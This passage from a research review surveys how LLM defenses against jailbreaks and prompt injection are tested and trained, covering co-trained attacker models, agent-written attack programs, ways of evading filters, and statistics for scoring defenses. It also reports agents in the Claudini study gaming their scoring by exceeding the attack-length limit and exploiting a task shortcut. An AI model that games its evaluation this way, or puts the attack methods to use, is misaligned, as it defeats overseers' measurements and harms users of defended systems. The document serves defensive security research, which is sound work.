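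Xiong and colleagues tested whether fresh attacks matter by reusing the first round's generated cases in every later round. On a 300-task sample, the resulting harnesses failed 54% to 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% with no defense. With new cases each round, they failed about 26% of the time. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that revising a defense against a fixed list of attacks can be a waste of effort. But Meta-Harness did well in the main tests with a fixed list, perhaps because the real benchmark cases were more useful than the ones HASTE generated in its first round.

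HASTE also did well on cases from another benchmark. A harness that learned from Agent-SafetyBench cut the unsafe rate on 93 STAC cases from 66.1% to 8.2%, compared with 4.7% for one that learned from STAC directly. Those 93 cases run in Agent-SafetyBench's simulated environments, so the result shows transfer to new attacks but not to new environments.

### Who attacked the revised defenses

The next table covers attacks that could react to the defense.

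| System | Adaptive attack | Who wrote it | What the attacker could see | Budget | Was the defense frozen first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | None reported on the finished model | | | | |
| HARD | Rewritten prompts; requests over several turns | Its developers and the AgentCanary team, which overlap | The agent's behavior and, in one attack, a judge's feedback | Not stated | Yes |
| Rule memory | Several disguises combined; no success rate given | Hu and Hooi | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
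| HASTE | New attack cases during revision; only fixed benchmarks afterwards | HASTE's own attack writer | The current code and earlier results | Five rounds | No, the code changed after each round |
| GuardrailAgent | Instructions added to the prompt; words replaced with synonyms | Chang and colleagues | For the synonyms, a score from the first check | Five fixed texts; up to 20 rewrites per prompt | Apparently |

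GuardrailAgent has the most detailed test. In the first part, Chang and colleagues tried to confuse the agent that reads each jailbreak prompt by adding one of five standard injections, all fixed texts that nobody had optimized. The agent's detection rate was 93.1% without an injection and between 85.9% and 93.1% with one, depending on the text.

In the second part, a language model replaced words with synonyms until the prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the similarity check, 48 got past the whole first agent, and 20 (1.4%) made the target model give a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The search stopped as soon as a prompt passed the similarity check, so it had no feedback from the later steps, and the rewording may have stopped some jailbreaks from working. As in the Gemini tests, the defense should be judged by the higher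 rate, 4.9%.

An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is finished, but a defense that an agent keeps rewriting is never finished. A tester can either freeze the current rules and attack those, or treat the revision process as the defense and look for attacks that the agent can't learn from.

The rule memory by Hu and Hooi learns nothing from a request that its classifier labels "benign", even if the answer turns out to be harmful. A jailbreak that the classifier mislabels could therefore work repeatedly without producing a rule. GuardrailAgent learns from a missed prompt only if its second agent catches the answer. When Chang and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, the first agent missed 13.7% of them and the second caught only 15.9% of those, so the feedback recorded nothing for the rest. Neither study reports an attack aimed at these gaps.

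### Revision begins after the attack

Each of these repairs starts from a known attack, usually one that has already worked. HASTE can start from a published description, but someone still has to discover the attack first.

Suppose attackers use a new method n times, and the defense needs k successes before it learns to block that method. Even if the repair then works perfectly and spoils nothing else,

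attack success rate = k / n

With k = 1, the rate is about 0.2% for a method used 520 times and 100% for a method used once. A long stream of similar prompts, like those in the rule-memory test, therefore produces a very low average almost by design. But an attacker who prepares one injection for one company's payment assistant needs only one success, and the agent repairs the defense after the money is gone.

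The value of a repair also depends on how general it is. HARD's policy helped a lot against new multi-turn attacks, while its gate rules barely helped. This fits other evidence on narrow training, such as MetaSecAlign's, but it's encouraging that a few failures can lead to a broad written principle. Broad principles can also cause over-refusal, which may have happened when GPT-5.5 rewrote HARD.

More revision doesn't reliably help either. Xiong and colleagues found that Meta-Harness and the version of HASTE without example cases both improved over the first rounds and then got worse. They attribute HASTE's decline to generated attacks that drifted away from the real threat, and Meta-Harness's to overfitting to the same few cases. When they introduced eight kinds of risk one after another, all three systems generally became less safe against the first kind as they adapted to the later ones.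 A defense that is constantly revised can therefore lose protection it once had, and its developer will notice only by rerunning the old attacks after every change.

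## Defenses built with attackers in the loop

A developer can look for successful attacks before release by paying people to attack early versions or by training a second model to attack the defense.

### Paid attackers and Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tried the first approach on jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most forbidden questions on a subject. The work started with a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask about. A language model used the list to write example requests and replies, then translated them and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the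 reply as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against an early version. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

That version refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute, so Anthropic built a more practical one. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it used 23.7% more compute. The 4.4% comes from a fixed suite, and the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the older version. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for about a week and challenged the public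 to get answers to eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

This is still a far better record than that of the twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues attacked, but the claim is also narrower. The classifiers cover only a few subjects, they don't defend against prompt injection, and getting one forbidden answer didn't count as breaking them.

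*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to exploit the older output classifier because it read the reply without the request, so the new one reads both together. A lightweight check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more compute. The system uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the new classifier on everything, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give.

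*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, which most of the paid attackers had failed to do. The attack's only feedback was whether each attempt had been flagged. It triggers a great many flags, so a provider that monitors accounts as well as single messages has a good chance of noticing it.

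### Training an attacker alongside the defense

Since people can't start again after every training step, OpenAI trains a model to do the attacking. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this for prompt injections:

1. The program picks a task for the defending model, a place where an outsider could plausibly write (an e-mail, say, or a web page), and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a key.
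2. The attacking model writes an injection, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises it, within a limited number of queries.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that goes beyond the threat model, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the final injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the injection worked. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
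6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round uses the new versions.

As in adversarial training on images, the search for attacks starts again each time the defender changes. The defender also has to finish the task, so it can't earn its full reward by refusing everything.

The loop can still overfit to its own attacker. Call the defense D and the attacker that trained it A. For any set of attackers B that the threat model allows and that includes A,

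ASR(D, A) ≤ max over B of ASR(D, B)

Training lowers the left side, but the right side falls with it only to the extent that A's attacks resemble what other attackers would try. The left side can also fall because A keeps repeating a few tricks that D now recognizes, in which case a falling success rate is weak evidence of safety.

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow style of attack. When they kept the defender fixed during training, the attacker got better at beating it but worse against others. They addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weak points.

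They also compared three sources of attacks for training a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender: a language model instructed to write attacks, the same model when it could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker trained alongside the defender. The co-trained attacker produced the defender that was most robust to held-out direct prompt injections, in which the user is the attacker.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

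GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On a copy of a 2025 public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human contestants in 13%, according to OpenAI's companion post, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red wouldn't try. Even so, resisting GPT-Red is much stronger evidence of robustness than resisting AgentDojo's template.

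How robust GPT-5.6 looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Who wrote the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 0.05% succeed | GPT-Red |
| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% succeed | GPT-Red, with access to the model |
| Replayed attacks from the 2025 contest | None succeed, after a manual check | People, against older models |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Between 11% and almost 50% succeed, depending on the set | Mostly GPT-Red |

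The last row contains the hardest material. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held one dataset in each domain and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Some of the failures may be labeling errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some tests.

The under-4% figure is an average over attempts. It could mean GPT-Red breaks a few scenarios nearly every time or many scenarios occasionally, and an attacker who can retry would do better than 4% either way. The test left out the other safeguards around OpenAI's products, which would make a real attack harder.

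GPT-Red trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so its attacks on GPT-5.6 are a little more independent than they sound, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The human attacks are the only ones in the table that clearly come from outside the loop, and they are a fixed suite. Jain and colleagues found that replayed attacks often fail on models they weren't written for, so replaying them makes most new models look more robust than they are. OpenAI also improved its score on Tensor Trust, another outside benchmark with a fixed list of attacks.

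OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red in training several releases before GPT-5.6, including GPT-5.5. In an outside test, GPT-5.5 still failed on most *BrowseSafe++* tasks once the attacks could adapt. The precursors were weaker than GPT-Red, and OpenAI reports large gains since. Finding out whether GPT-5.6 is more robust would require an outside adaptive test of that model, and neither the paper nor the post reports one.

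OpenAI says general abilities were unaffected and tests for over-refusal found no problem, so the gains came from resisting malicious instructions. The work mostly concerns prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks. In a post about its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which keep changing, and expects that it will need to keep strengthening its defenses.

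### CoER and an attacker from outside

Academic groups have built smaller versions of this loop, and some groups tested theirs against attackers they hadn't trained. *CoER* (Boyang Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist prompt injection. CoER's attacker can plant several injections during one task and sees what the agent did after each one.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defender in three stages. They first fine-tuned the attacker, another copy of the same Qwen model, on successful attacks written by larger models. They then trained the attacker and defender against each other, keeping older versions of both in play so that neither would forget how to handle earlier opponents. Finally, they used the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They collected 5,760 runs, mostly ones in which the stronger model had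 finished the user's task without being fooled, and fine-tuned the defender to imitate them.

In the second stage, the defender earned 1 point for finishing safely, lost 0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and lost 1 for falling for the attack. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version of the defender | Fixed templates | CoER's own attacker | Attacks written by GPT-5.4 (AgentLAB) |
|---|---|---|---|
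| Before training | 13.1% | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After training against the attacker | 4.4% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After imitating the stronger models | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14.1% |

On AgentLAB, another group's benchmark, GPT-5.4 adapted its attacks to the agent. The final stage cut the success rate of CoER's own attacker more than a hundredfold, but cut GPT-5.4's only from 15.8% to 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with 949 cases. This is direct evidence of overfitting to the training attacker. The stronger models had been demonstrating how to deal with CoER's attackers in particular.

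The final stage also helped somewhat outside the loop. On a harder set of fixed injections from InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 2.0%, and on AgentLAB the share of tasks the agent finished safely rose from 70% to 77%. The defender seems to have learned something general about injections, but much less than a reader would infer from the 0.2%.

CoER's attacker is also not very demanding. Zhang and colleagues ran it against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model without CoER's training, and it succeeded 7.8% of the time. The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* broke the same model in 81% of scenarios. The two sets of scenarios only partly overlap, and the search attack could use hundreds of queries on each scenario, while CoER's attacker had one run through the task. But a defense that limits CoER's attacker to a 0.2% success rate could still fail often against an attacker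 with many more queries.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger attacks. When four saved attackers got two attempts each at every case, the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% to 4.97%. They also froze the finished defender and kept training the attacker against it, as an adaptive attack should, and the success rate peaked at 0.59%. That last result is weak evidence of robustness because, as with RAISED, an attacker that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

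In a separate comparison, fine-tuning the untrained model on the stronger models' responses to ordinary fixed attacks, without any co-training, reduced the success rate of CoER's attacker to 15.0%. Using responses to the trained attackers instead reduced it to 6.0%, and also starting from the co-trained defender reduced it to 0.25%. Good demonstrations therefore accounted for much of the reduction and the trained attacker for the rest, at least when measured against that same attacker.

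Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender share a base model, and that a different kind of attacker might expose weaknesses theirs misses. This appears to happen in the AgentLAB column.

### CoDeL and the value of a moving target

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) began by rewriting 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand. They kept each attack's goal, position and target tool, but made the malicious step part of a plausible workflow so that the agent went wrong a few steps later. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a filter that checks an agent's steps, so both defenses had evidently learned what the usual injections look like.

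CoDeL's attacker is a search program, not a trained model. It uses a language model, GLM-5.2, to write injections and keeps a record of what has worked on each task. It favors attacks that succeed and whose effects take a while to appear. After each round of searching, the defender, a small open model, trains on the attacks that got through, with separate rewards for staying safe and for carrying out the user's task.

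Yang and colleagues also ran the process with one side frozen, which is the most useful part of the study. The table shows attack success rates during training.

| Which side changes | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender, against AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

After three rounds, the fixed attacks succeeded only 4.5% of the time, and the defender had little more to learn from them. In the main AgentDojo test, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the co-trained defender and 36.4% for the untrained model. A developer who went by the training score would still prefer the defender trained on fixed attacks, because its score was a perfect 0%. Against the frozen defender, which did not adapt, the same attack search more than doubled its success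 rate.

CoDeL's headline figure of 4.2% comes from AgentDojo's ordinary injections. The co-trained defender also completed more tasks than the untrained model when there was no attack, 77.9% against 63.2%.

Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL against two outside adaptive attacks, AutoDojo by Ma and colleagues and another suite called ASPI. These succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, two to three times the headline rate. MetaSecAlign did worse, at 18.9% and 17.5%. These are decent results for CoDeL, but both suites are built on AgentDojo, where the defender had trained, so only the attacks were new. AutoDojo's 18.9% against MetaSecAlign is also far below the 96% that the search attack reached on a larger version, which suggests that AutoDojo is a fairly weak test.

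Yang and colleagues don't report how the defender trained on fixed attacks performs against AutoDojo or ASPI. That comparison would show whether training against an attacker that changes during training is what helps against attacks from outside training, or whether any reasonable training with the same rewards would have done as well.

### DARWIN and other people's co-trained defenses

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a filter that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches a chatbot. Its attacker collects jailbreak strategies from public sources, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that work on a small test model. The collection grew from 50 strategies to 200. Over 20 rounds, the attacker disguised prompts to fool the current filter, and the filter trained on the results.

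Most of the training prompts were harmless, and the attacker disguised many of those too, which keeps the filter from learning that anything oddly phrased is an attack. When Qi and colleagues left out the disguised harmless prompts, the filter let through only 59% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, compared with 80% for the full version. On easier sets, such as school-science questions, the full version lets through nearly everything.

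DARWIN's headline result is an average recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) of 95.0% on nine public benchmarks, compared with 89.0% for the best competing filter. All nine benchmarks are fixed lists, and several consist of plain harmful requests with little or no disguise, so the result is better evidence that DARWIN recognizes harmful topics than that it resists attackers trying to evade it.

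Qi and colleagues also ran a more informative test, using whole families of jailbreaks and 100 harmful requests that they had kept out of training. The finished filter let through 26% of these prompts, compared with 54% for an earlier version and 49% for a filter trained against an attacker limited to its first 50 strategies, so letting the attacker add strategies clearly helped. But 26% is about five times the 5% that the headline implies, and nobody had adapted these prompts to the filter. Qi and colleagues say that new attacks still expose weaknesses, and they argue for continuing the loop for that reason. They don't report an outside adaptive attack on the finished filter.

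Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker on the released models from two other groups' defenses, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. Both defenses train a chatbot against an attacking model, much as GPT-Red does but on a far smaller scale. The attacker had up to 60 queries per request and a collection of strategies fixed beforehand.

| Co-trained defender | Attack success rate | Average queries per request |
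|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 92% | 20.6 |

These models had all trained against an attacker that was trying to beat them, but DARWIN's attacker, which they had not trained against, broke them almost every time. DARWIN's attacker is strong, and also succeeded on 93.7% of requests to GPT-5.5 and 78.2% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qi and colleagues give no figures for the same small models without co-training, so the co-training may have helped a little. The Lifelong Safety Alignment model did take about seven times as many queries to break as the weakest MAGIC model, but none of the models was hard to break.

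## AI agents as the adaptive attacker

The attackers used to train the defenses in the last section mostly apply one general procedure to every model. Many of the damaging re-tests described earlier relied instead on people who studied a particular defense, worked out why it seemed to succeed, and chose or wrote an attack for it. An expert has to redo that work each time the defense changes, so researchers have been trying to automate it too, using agents.

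### Seventy-five image defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could break published image defenses on its own. Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 2020 study that concluded adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers for defenses, narrowed the results to 211 clearly different ones with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still didn't run after a few hours of work. The code from 46 papers ran, giving 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 simplified defenses from a Google self-study course, whose writers designed them to be easy to analyze.

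For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working copy of the defended classifier, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much each image may be changed. It has to return altered versions of the images within that limit, and may use any method and any amount of computing. A program then measures the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. The defense counts as broken if that accuracy is less than half the classifier's accuracy on the originals.

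| Attacking agent | Real defenses broken | Exercise-style defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose coding agents | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best scores were 21% on real defenses and 75% on exercises, achieved by different models. The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). The models in the table are all more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

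Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defenses, and in nearly three-quarters of those failures it hadn't yet attacked anything. It had four steps to complete: get the classifier running in a standard form, make it possible to compute a gradient, try a one-step attack, and extend that to many steps. It never finished the first step on 20 of the defenses, and it couldn't get a gradient on another 9. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

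In most of the other failures, the agent had a gradient, but following it didn't lead to an adversarial image, and the agent never found a fix. The same problem had fooled the defenses' developers. A developer who ran this agent in 2025 could have reported that the defense survived an automated adaptive attack, when it had often survived because its code was awkward to work with.

In the first row, the general-purpose agents broke nothing, while an agent that Carlini and colleagues built for the task, with the four steps laid out for it, broke up to 11 of the 51 real defenses. A report that an AI agent failed to break a defense is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of agent was used.

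### Agents that write better attack programs

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a narrower job. They rewrote the program that searches for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. The searches are white-box and related to GCG.

Each agent started with the code and results of 33 published attack methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new version, ran it and checked the score. Every version had the same computing budget, so searching for longer wasn't a legitimate way for an agent to raise its score. The researchers then scored the finished attacks on targets the agents hadn't seen.

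The first test was against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message breaks a given policy. An attacker has to get past a filter like this to reach the chatbot behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best programs from two separate runs got past the filter on 75% and 80% of those requests, compared with 47.5% for the strongest published method.

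The 80% is probably a little high, because it comes from whichever version in each run did best on the 40 test requests, and that version was therefore chosen partly by luck. With 40 requests, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, but the lead over the older methods is too large for luck to explain, and it appeared in two independent runs.

In the second test, the agents developed their attack programs on three small models, without access to the target. Their task was to make a model output a random sequence. The researchers then used the programs for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign-70B, where the attack had to make the model print a fixed word instead of answering the user. The best program succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best of 25 older published methods succeeded on 82%, even after an automatic tuner had run 100 trials to adjust each method's settings.

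This is a strong result for automated attack research, but it doesn't show an agent studying a defense. The winning program was a better general search with nothing specific to MetaSecAlign, and it was then used to find a working string against the finished model. The 100% also isn't comparable with the 96% from the 2025 search attack, which didn't use the weights and had to make the model carry out simulated office tasks.

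The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best program scored 2.12 on a measure of how far the target model remained from the output the attacker wanted, where lower is better. With the full library of 33 methods, it reached 0.12. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 6.03 and 1.06. Most progress came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports few new ideas.

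The agents also cheated, much as the defense-building agents did. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began lengthening the attack string beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. Its score improved greatly on the training request but not on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the practice task in only eight attempts. The shortcut version got the best score of all, even on held-out sequences from that task, but on a different task, attacking MetaSecAlign, it did worse than the tuned older methods did.

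Other researchers have adapted the same loop to attacks written in readable text or code. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps an edit if it raises the score given by three judge models. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) has a model write attack strategies as code and saves the successful ones as reference for later rounds. A fixed program checks the outcome in that paper, which gives the attacker less to exploit than a panel of judge models does.

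### Whether an agent can replace the expert

Tramèr and colleagues justified their 2020 conclusion partly by arguing that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. For each defense, they read the paper and the code, guessed why it might fail, wrote an attack to test the guess, and revised it after each failure. An agent can at least attempt each of these steps, which a fixed program like AutoAttack can't.

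There is much less evidence that agents do this as well as experts. AutoAdvExBench tests the right skill, but its scores are old, and the scores on real defenses are low. Claudini's agents are newer and beat every published method they started from, but their task was closer to engineering than to diagnosis. The most direct evidence on language-model defenses is the report, mentioned earlier, that AI coding assistants raised attack success against Data Sentinel and MELON. Both defenses rely on a hidden check that the attacker has to understand, so the assistants probably did some diagnosis.

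*Claudini* nevertheless argues that any new defense should at least withstand agent-driven attack, and that its robustness claims aren't credible if it can't. The argument doesn't require agents to match experts, only to find holes that developers would otherwise miss, at a price developers can afford. The case on price is good, since Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in 2025. Attackers can also afford it. Kimi K2.6, an open model, wrote attack programs about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can't assume that only a few laboratories have such tools.

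The objection comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues say that developers shouldn't rely on countering any single attack, because defeating one fixed strategy is usually easy. People in their competition also broke scenarios that their search program missed. RPO is an example of the danger. A program had tuned it against automated attacks, and it still failed the 2025 re-test.

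The two positions are compatible in principle. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense that fails against any adaptive attack isn't robust, and *Claudini* adds an easy way to look for such an attack. Neither claims that a defense that survives is safe. They conflict in practice because developers and their agents tend to optimize for whatever test they must pass. An agent that designs defenses could call an attacking agent after every revision and optimize to lower that attacker's success rate. The result could resemble CoER, whose defender learned to stop its own attacker much better than it stopped GPT-5.4.

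A fresh agent that writes new attacks for each version of a defense should be harder to overfit than a list of prompts. How much harder depends on how varied its attacks are, and Claudini gives some reason to doubt that they vary much. Its two best agents, from different companies, independently arrived at the same central idea. A defense that happened to block that idea would look strong against both.

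*Claudini* also published all of its attack programs. Running them is easier than setting up an agent, giving it a library and supervising it for 100 rounds, so developers may be tempted to do only that. They would then be using a stronger AutoAttack, which is useful, but the programs no longer change in response to the defense.

### When the attacker fails

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that an attack paper only has to show that one attack exists, while a defense paper implicitly claims that none does. An agent's success rate, like any other attacker's, is only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve, and the gap can be large.

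*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an attacker made up of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents write injections, test them on the defending model, share notes and look at each other's best attempts. Together they get 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the defending model is helping a user with one task when a tool returns text containing the injection. The attack succeeds if the model then calls an unrelated tool with the right details.

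The table gives the share of scenarios broken. Rows are defending models, and columns are the models that powered the attacking agents.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
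| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The Flash models broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, so an evaluator with only those attackers would have found nothing wrong. A margin of error wouldn't have helped. The result suggests that their true success rate is below 3%, since an attacker with a 3% chance in each scenario would fail in all 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but that limit applies only to the attackers tested. A stronger attacker broke 13% of the scenarios with the same number of tries and 34% with about twice as many.

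Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker mostly harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure, to test whether a model follows planted instructions when it can't reject them for looking malicious. Such goals are probably easier to achieve than stealing a password, so the attack success rates shouldn't be read as rates of real damage. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. Google's newest model did best in this test, which Google ran itself, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on that ranking, because every model failed at least a third of the time against the strongest attacker.

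The failure rate also depends on how many attempts the same attacker gets. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed 3.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 20.0% when it had fifteen, so a developer could honestly report either figure.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. When Kurakin and colleagues let the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker read the defending model's reasoning, its success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 8%. Gradient attacks like Claudini's need the model's weights, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) could run them on open models from Google and Alibaba but had to use a query-only attack on GPT-5. If the minimum bar means white-box search, then outsiders can't apply it to a closed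 model, and the public depends on the company to run the test and publish the result.

Kurakin and colleagues tested their agents with and without a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weaker attacker (another copy of 3.8 Flash) succeeded 27% of the time with the library and 9% without it. The stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, did about equally well either way, at 66% and 65%. But when it started with an empty library and added each successful attack, it reached 95%, because what it learned in early scenarios helped in later ones. An evaluator who resets the attacker before every scenario may therefore miss many of the attacks that a persistent attacker would find.

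The choice of search method can matter as much as any of these. Ma and colleagues gave several automated black-box attackers the same number of queries. Against PIGuard, the best earlier attack succeeded 18.1% of the time and AutoDojo 28.0%. But *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, found that AutoDojo barely beat AgentDojo's original attacks when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the defended agent. The paper left AutoDojo out of its adaptive results because it put so little pressure on the defense, rather than reporting the low success rate as evidence of robustness.

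Kurakin and colleagues think human attackers may be running out of ideas too, at least against Gemini. Their evidence is that recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks replayed from Gray Swan's public competition. But people wrote those attacks for other models, so people who attacked the new models directly might do much better.

Most researchers who build strong adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the only one that others can rerun is part of Prompt Siren, a toolkit from Meta. When Kurakin's team ran it on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's protections outside the model turned on, it broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of the team's own attacker, limited to 25 tries per scenario, broke 6. Both numbers are low, but a developer with only the public tool would have found a third as many failures.

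## How to score a defense that an agent designed

When an agent has tried 150 versions of a defense and kept the one with the best score, that score is usually too good. The winning version may have been lucky on the test prompts, and the test may lack attacks that people will use later. Testing the winner on new prompts corrects for the luck but not for the missing attacks.

### Luck in picking the best of many

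Suppose an agent builds 150 defenses that all truly block 80% of attacks, and tests each on 200 prompts. One score then has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 150 such scores lies, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will appear to block about 87% of attacks, 7 points more than it really does. Its attack success rate will look like 13% when it is 20%, although all 150 defenses are equally good.

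This calculation assumes that the results on the 200 prompts are independent and that the 150 defenses make independent errors. If the prompts come from 20 templates, and a defense tends to stop either all ten prompts from a template or none, the test gives little more information than 20 prompts would, and the standard error could approach 9 points. If the 150 defenses are variations on one method, they will mostly fail on the same prompts, so their scores will differ less and luck will contribute less to the winner's score. This second effect probably applies to the jailbreak searches, in which the agents nearly always settled on one family of methods.

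Adding prompts to the test reduces the expected error in the winning defense's score more than trying fewer defenses does. Using 800 prompts lowers the error to under 4 points, while trying 150 defenses instead of 1,500 lowers it only from about 9 points to about 7.

In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Luck matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly the same. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) notes that near a strong baseline, the differences between an agent's candidates are often within the evaluation's noise and can come from tuning a few settings.

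To correct for luck, the tester scores the winner once on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The new score has the same 2.8-point standard error but is as likely to be too low as too high. A developer who tests three equally good finalists on the new prompts and reports the best score brings back about 2.4 points of bias.

### Attacks that the suite lacks

A test with 20,000 prompts would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points, but if the prompts all came from the same known attacks, the defense could still fail nine times out of ten against a new one. If q is the share of future attempts that use attacks missing from the suite,

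future ASR = (1 − q) × ASR on known attacks + q × ASR on new attacks

If known attacks succeed 20% of the time and new ones 90%, the future success rate is 27% when one attempt in ten uses a new attack, and 90% when they all do. Attackers choose this share, q, and it's likely to rise once somebody publishes an attack that works. Testing more prompts from the old suite doesn't help a developer estimate q.

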